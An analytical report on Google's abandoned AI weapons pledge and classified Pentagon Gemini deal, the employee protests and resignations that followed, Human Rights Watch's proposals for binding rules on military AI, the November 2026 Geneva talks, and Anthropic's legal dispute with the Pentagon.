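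An earlier contract suggests that Google might have signed anyway. In 2021, while the pledge was in force, Google and Amazon agreed to a $1.2 billion cloud deal with Israel called Project Nimbus. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract barred both companies from denying service to particular parts of the Israeli government. Google has said that it did not direct the work at highly sensitive or classified military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. Even so, under those terms it could not refuse a customer such as the defence ministry, which is hard to reconcile with a promise about what its AI would be used for.

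The reported terms allow lawful target generation, so they permit what Amnesty warned about, but they don't establish that the Pentagon has used Gemini that way. By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Warren, 2026) that the Pentagon had given Congress and the public no meaningful information about contractual limits or how it was using the tools. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that today's language models are too large and slow to run on a drone, but worried about the precedent, because Google would find it hard to tighten these terms once more capable systems arrived.

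### The drone swarm contest

The best evidence that Google still has limits is that it withdrew from the Pentagon's drone swarm contest after an ethics review. Entrants had to turn spoken commands into digital instructions to coordinate a group of autonomous drones. According to Tom's Hardware, Google told the government on 11 February 2026 that it was pulling out, officially citing a lack of resources. News of the ethics review came out on the day Google signed the classified deal.

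A year after removing its AI weapons pledge in 2025, Google gave up a chance at a large prize for work that was plainly about weapons. This counts against the more alarming readings of the removal, including HRW's headline, and supports Hassabis's claim that Google's internal committees can make hard decisions.

Turner credits Google for withdrawing from the drone contest but argues that an ethics review can't provide the same safeguard on the classified deal. The contest gave reviewers a specific project to examine, whereas the April agreement gives the Pentagon general access. The Pentagon can attempt similar work without asking Google, and nobody will tell Google when an officer uses Gemini to plan a bombing. Turner adds that Anthropic's chief executive doesn't know what part, if any, the company's model Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

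### Staff leverage in 2018 and 2026

HRW said the old principles at least gave workers something to cite. The 2026 protest is a test of this, because employees were opposing a broader military agreement than Maven and no longer had a weapons clause to cite.

Some Google employees turned to earlier pledges instead. According to Turner, Google promised when it bought DeepMind in 2014 that the laboratory's AI would never be used for military purposes. In 2018, Hassabis, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and DeepMind itself also signed a public pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner collected about 250 colleagues' signatures on a petition to Dean, hoping that Pichai would be swayed if someone as important as Dean threatened to resign.

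Turner also spent vacation days writing a 25-page alternative to the Pentagon's terms. It included a seven-person review body, with two members from the cloud business, that would advise on contracts and could delay them by up to ten days. If executives overruled the body, Google's AI staff would learn of it in a yearly report. Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis on 1 April 2026. Hassabis referred it to two senior policy staff, but Turner never received an assessment, and Google signed before the end of the month.

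The larger protest was a letter to Pichai. More than 600 employees had signed it by 27 April, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents who gave their names, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. They asked Google to refuse all classified work, saying harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Google signed the deal that afternoon, according to Bloomberg's source.

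Instead of negotiating, management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to do so, Nolan reported. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said the company had never clearly told staff about the contract, and that many had not heard of it. By early May the letter had about a thousand signatures, a quarter of the number in 2018.

The lack of a written pledge is only one possible reason for this defeat. In 2018 Google could drop Maven with little harm to its business. In 2026 OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing them, so Google could present refusal as a serious business risk. Nolan's source also thought staff had less bargaining power because AI was reducing the number of people companies needed. A weapons clause would have embarrassed management, but it probably wouldn't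 have outweighed these pressures.

In March 2026, some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven after the 2018 protest, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. Dean and other Google researchers had just signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which made the officials more worried that Google might back out again. Staff pressure may have slowed the deal, but it didn't visibly improve the terms.

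Several employees who had objected unsuccessfully resigned. Turner was one of them, and published an essay about it in July. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for the security of Android, Google's phone software, called resignation "unavoidable" in a letter to colleagues headed "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass", according to TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has 'Lost Its Moral Compass'* (2026) reported Mayrhofer's complaint that top managers had decided such matters without any debate in the company.

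Two other changes among senior staff are harder to interpret. Dean left in August, and Turner welcomed this as consistent with the 2018 pledge but acknowledged that no public information connects it to the Pentagon deal. That same month, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) described the move in the context of delayed models, pressure from competitors and resignations over the April deal.

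In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had worked on making electricity grids more efficient, resigned over Google's contracts with the US and Israeli militaries. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that she had stopped working the day after news of the April agreement, using sick leave and holiday. She had first tried to change the company from within. She told Breese that a senior manager turned down her request to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting, and that links she posted to news articles disappeared from internal channels if they contained the word "genocide".

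Liguori spoke publicly despite a clause in her contract that barred her for life from disparaging Google. In early November DeepMind staff challenged the clause, warning that it could silence concerns about AI safety, and Google said it would ease the terms for new employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). An executive then told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving, Breese reported on 6 November. Staff had won this concession within weeks, but the Pentagon agreement stayed in place.

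## What binding rules did Human Rights Watch want, and do they exist?

In its 2025 dispatch, Human Rights Watch called for "regulation and enforceable law" but did not name a bill, a treaty or a regulator. The group's other publications are much more specific, but they mostly cover what armies may do, with little on what a company such as Google may sell.

### The treaty on autonomous weapons

HRW was campaigning against autonomous weapons before Google published its AI Principles. Its 2012 report *Losing Humanity* called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons, as described in Popular Science's *Human Rights Watch Wants An International Ban On Autonomous Killer Robots*. A year later HRW co-founded the campaign Stop Killer Robots, which now has more than 300 member organisations.

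The proposal has since become more detailed. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, describes a treaty covering every weapon that selects and engages targets using sensor data, in war and in policing. States would have a general duty to keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force. They would ban autonomous weapons that by their nature operate without such control or that target people. They would regulate all other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting where and for how long they may operate and making sure that operators understand them and can intervene. These rules could allow a missile defence system that shoots down incoming rockets but would ban a drone that searches for people by their body heat.

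HRW also wants states to negotiate the treaty in a forum that decides by vote. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus. In May 2025, Human Rights Watch (2025) argued for the UN General Assembly instead, because it includes every UN member and gives more attention to human rights.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), published in March, urged governments then meeting in Geneva to support and strengthen "the draft treaty". But the diplomats' mandate, quoted in a United Nations (2025) document, was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so they had not agreed that it would be a treaty.

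### The June 2026 briefing

Software that helps people choose targets is a separate problem, which HRW took up in a briefing for informal UN talks in Geneva. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) asks states to stop using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" immediately, and to disclose what part AI plays in their use of force. The moratorium would last until states:

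- keep unreliable data, and data gathered in violation of human rights, out of systems that contribute to the use of force;
- ensure meaningful human control over every system used in military operations, at a speed and scale that its users can follow;
- ensure that people make informed decisions about life and death, and do not simply approve what a machine recommends;
- require all systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

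HRW also wants states to develop common practices for testing, legal reviews and audits, and to give victims a way to obtain redress. The requirement that systems be explainable is particularly demanding because engineers cannot fully trace why a large language model gave a particular answer. For those models, the moratorium might never end.

All these recommendations are for states. On companies, HRW again cites the UN Guiding Principles but does not recommend that states make them legally binding. The briefing therefore leaves open what law, if any, should limit the military products a company may supply.

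### How the rules would apply to one sale

Suppose a defence ministry buys access to a general-purpose language model and connects it to its intelligence files. The model ranks 500 people by how likely they are to be enemy commanders, and an officer approves or rejects each name before a strike.

Something similar has reportedly happened. Human Rights Watch notes that during the US air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, US forces reportedly used a targeting platform that included Anthropic's model Claude to identify priority targets and help select munitions. The table shows how different kinds of rule would affect the hypothetical sale.

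| Rule | Effect on the sale or the ranking | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty banning some autonomous weapons | Probably none, because an officer approves each attack | No treaty; government experts report in 2028 |
| Moratorium on AI-based targeting | The ministry would have to stop relying on the ranking | A proposal by campaigners |
| National limit on military use | Could require enough time and evidence to check each name | The US has a Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, which does not cover this use |
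| Law making companies examine their human rights effects | The seller would have to ask about the ministry's plans and act on serious risks | The EU has such a law, but it does not cover how customers use a product |
| Export controls | Could block a sale to a foreign ministry, but not to the seller's own government | Many countries control arms and some civilian technology with military uses |

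The first row depends on how the treaty is worded. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would not affect the ranking, but HRW's proposed general duty of meaningful human control might. +972 Magazine, which HRW cites, reported that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person nominated by Lavender, a pace of about 180 names an hour. Few people would call this meaningful control, but a government could still argue that a person had approved every strike.

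HRW's moratorium is aimed at this kind of case, but it also has a gap. A ministry could argue that the ranking was only one of several sources its officers consulted, and so was not "the basis" for their decisions.

### Existing laws and their military exclusions

Europe's two best-known AI laws do not provide binding rules for AI weapons. The EU's AI Act of 2024 excludes AI systems that are placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU still has duties under the Act, such as documenting the model, but the Act would not govern a ministry's dedicated targeting system. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights goes further by excluding national defence altogether, and it also lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security.

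The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive applies to the seller of a language model, but it doesn't cover what a ministry does with the model. The directive requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their own operations and supply chains. On the customer side, it covers only the distribution, transport and storage of a product on the company's behalf.

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012, sets US policy on autonomous weapons. It says that such weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive has never banned autonomous weapons, and it gives the Pentagon a lot of room to decide what is "appropriate". In its March article, Human Rights Watch (HRW) wrote that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 had "apparently removed" the requirement. That is uncertain, because the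 memo sets out a strategy for adopting AI faster, and HRW did not point to any change in the directive itself.

Even if the directive is intact, it is a weak safeguard because the defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Congress has required only that the Pentagon report changes within 30 days. Google could likewise rewrite its 2018 pledge on its own.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

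Supporters of a treaty had high hopes for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, because António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. A group of government experts had adopted a report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. Shortly before the conference, it warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failure to act would leave civilians "dangerously exposed".

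*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. The main proposal was to agree a legally binding protocol by 2028. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes a Swiss news report that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of binding talks.

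Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two EU diplomats who said that the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts.

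Any one of the CCW's 128 member states can block a decision, so the supporters gave up one phrase after another during the final night. Løvold (2026) followed the drafts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, written for Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the outcome. Under the draft at about 2 a.m., states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and they were gone by 3:30. On 21 November the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without specifying whether it would be binding. Government experts are to report back in 2028.

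The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The new wording goes slightly further than the old mandate, because diplomats who had been compiling elements of a possible instrument must now draft the instrument itself. But the instrument could be entirely voluntary, and Russia or the United States can still veto it.

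### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Without binding rules, the limits on military AI depend on what suppliers and governments will accept in a contract. Anthropic's terms prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts. Anthropic refused the new terms on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the use of Claude in Pentagon systems a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

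Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts. A federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, but on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a parallel case. Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear that case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree.

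The dispute supports HRW's case for legislation for a reason HRW did not spell out. If Congress banned fully autonomous weapons, building one would no longer be a "lawful use", so every contract with that wording, including Google's, would no longer allow it. No company would have to risk its business by insisting on that limit.

Anthropic's red lines were also narrow. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues point out in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* that the red lines might allow mass surveillance of people outside the United States and targeting systems that are not fully autonomous. In the California case, five rights and technology groups argued in Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026) that Anthropic and the Pentagon were fighting over weapons with no human involvement while ignoring the harm from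 AI targeting already in use.

### Objections to binding rules

Opponents of a treaty argue that existing law is enough. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey told the expert group that the words "control" and "human judgment" in the group's report created no new legal standards, and that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. The Pentagon likewise says the law already governs its operations. HRW agrees that existing law applies but wants a treaty to clarify and strengthen it. It has made this case for years with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, including in *Crunch Time on Killer Robots*.

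HRW argues in its June briefing that an army that chooses a fast AI tool cannot then use lack of time as an excuse for skipping checks on civilians. This helps HRW's opponents, because if it is right, 20-second approvals already violate existing law. But a ban on a type of weapon applies before anyone uses it, while investigators usually apply existing law after people have died. They also need to know what the commander knew, which armies tend to keep secret.

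A treaty might also restrain only the countries that obey it. If Russia stayed out, its opponents could end up fighting faster weapons with slower ones. Campaigners can point to the 1997 landmine treaty, which states negotiated outside the CCW. Most countries joined it, although the United States, Russia and China did not. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave it because of the threat from Russia. Autonomous weapons would also be harder to police than mines. An inspector can't tell from a drone's appearance whether it needs a person's approval to fire, and a software update could remove that step. The objection is therefore strong against a total ban, but weaker against limits that serve an army's own interests, such as refusing to field a system that it can't test properly.

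Defining autonomy has been a problem since the campaign began, and Popular Science raised it when HRW published its first report. HRW would define the treaty's scope broadly, so that states need not agree on exactly when a weapon becomes "fully" autonomous, and then ban only the worst types. Much of the difficulty then lies in defining "meaningful human control", which HRW breaks down into things a state can test, such as whether the operator can intervene and how large an area the weapon covers. States have made some progress too. By December 2025 the expert group's working text described these weapons as able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention, although Dorsey and colleagues note that states still disagreed about definitions.

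Finally, defence officials argue that elected governments, not private companies, should decide how a country fights. This is a persuasive argument against leaving the rules to Google or Anthropic, and HRW would agree that public law should set the limits, but it does not justify having no law. Hegseth imposed the "any lawful use" policy by directive, and voters cannot easily judge contracts whose terms are secret. A government's right to choose its weapons also does not oblige every company to help build them. Dorsey and colleagues ask who interprets the law when a company and the military disagree, and under an "any lawful use" contract it is largely the military.
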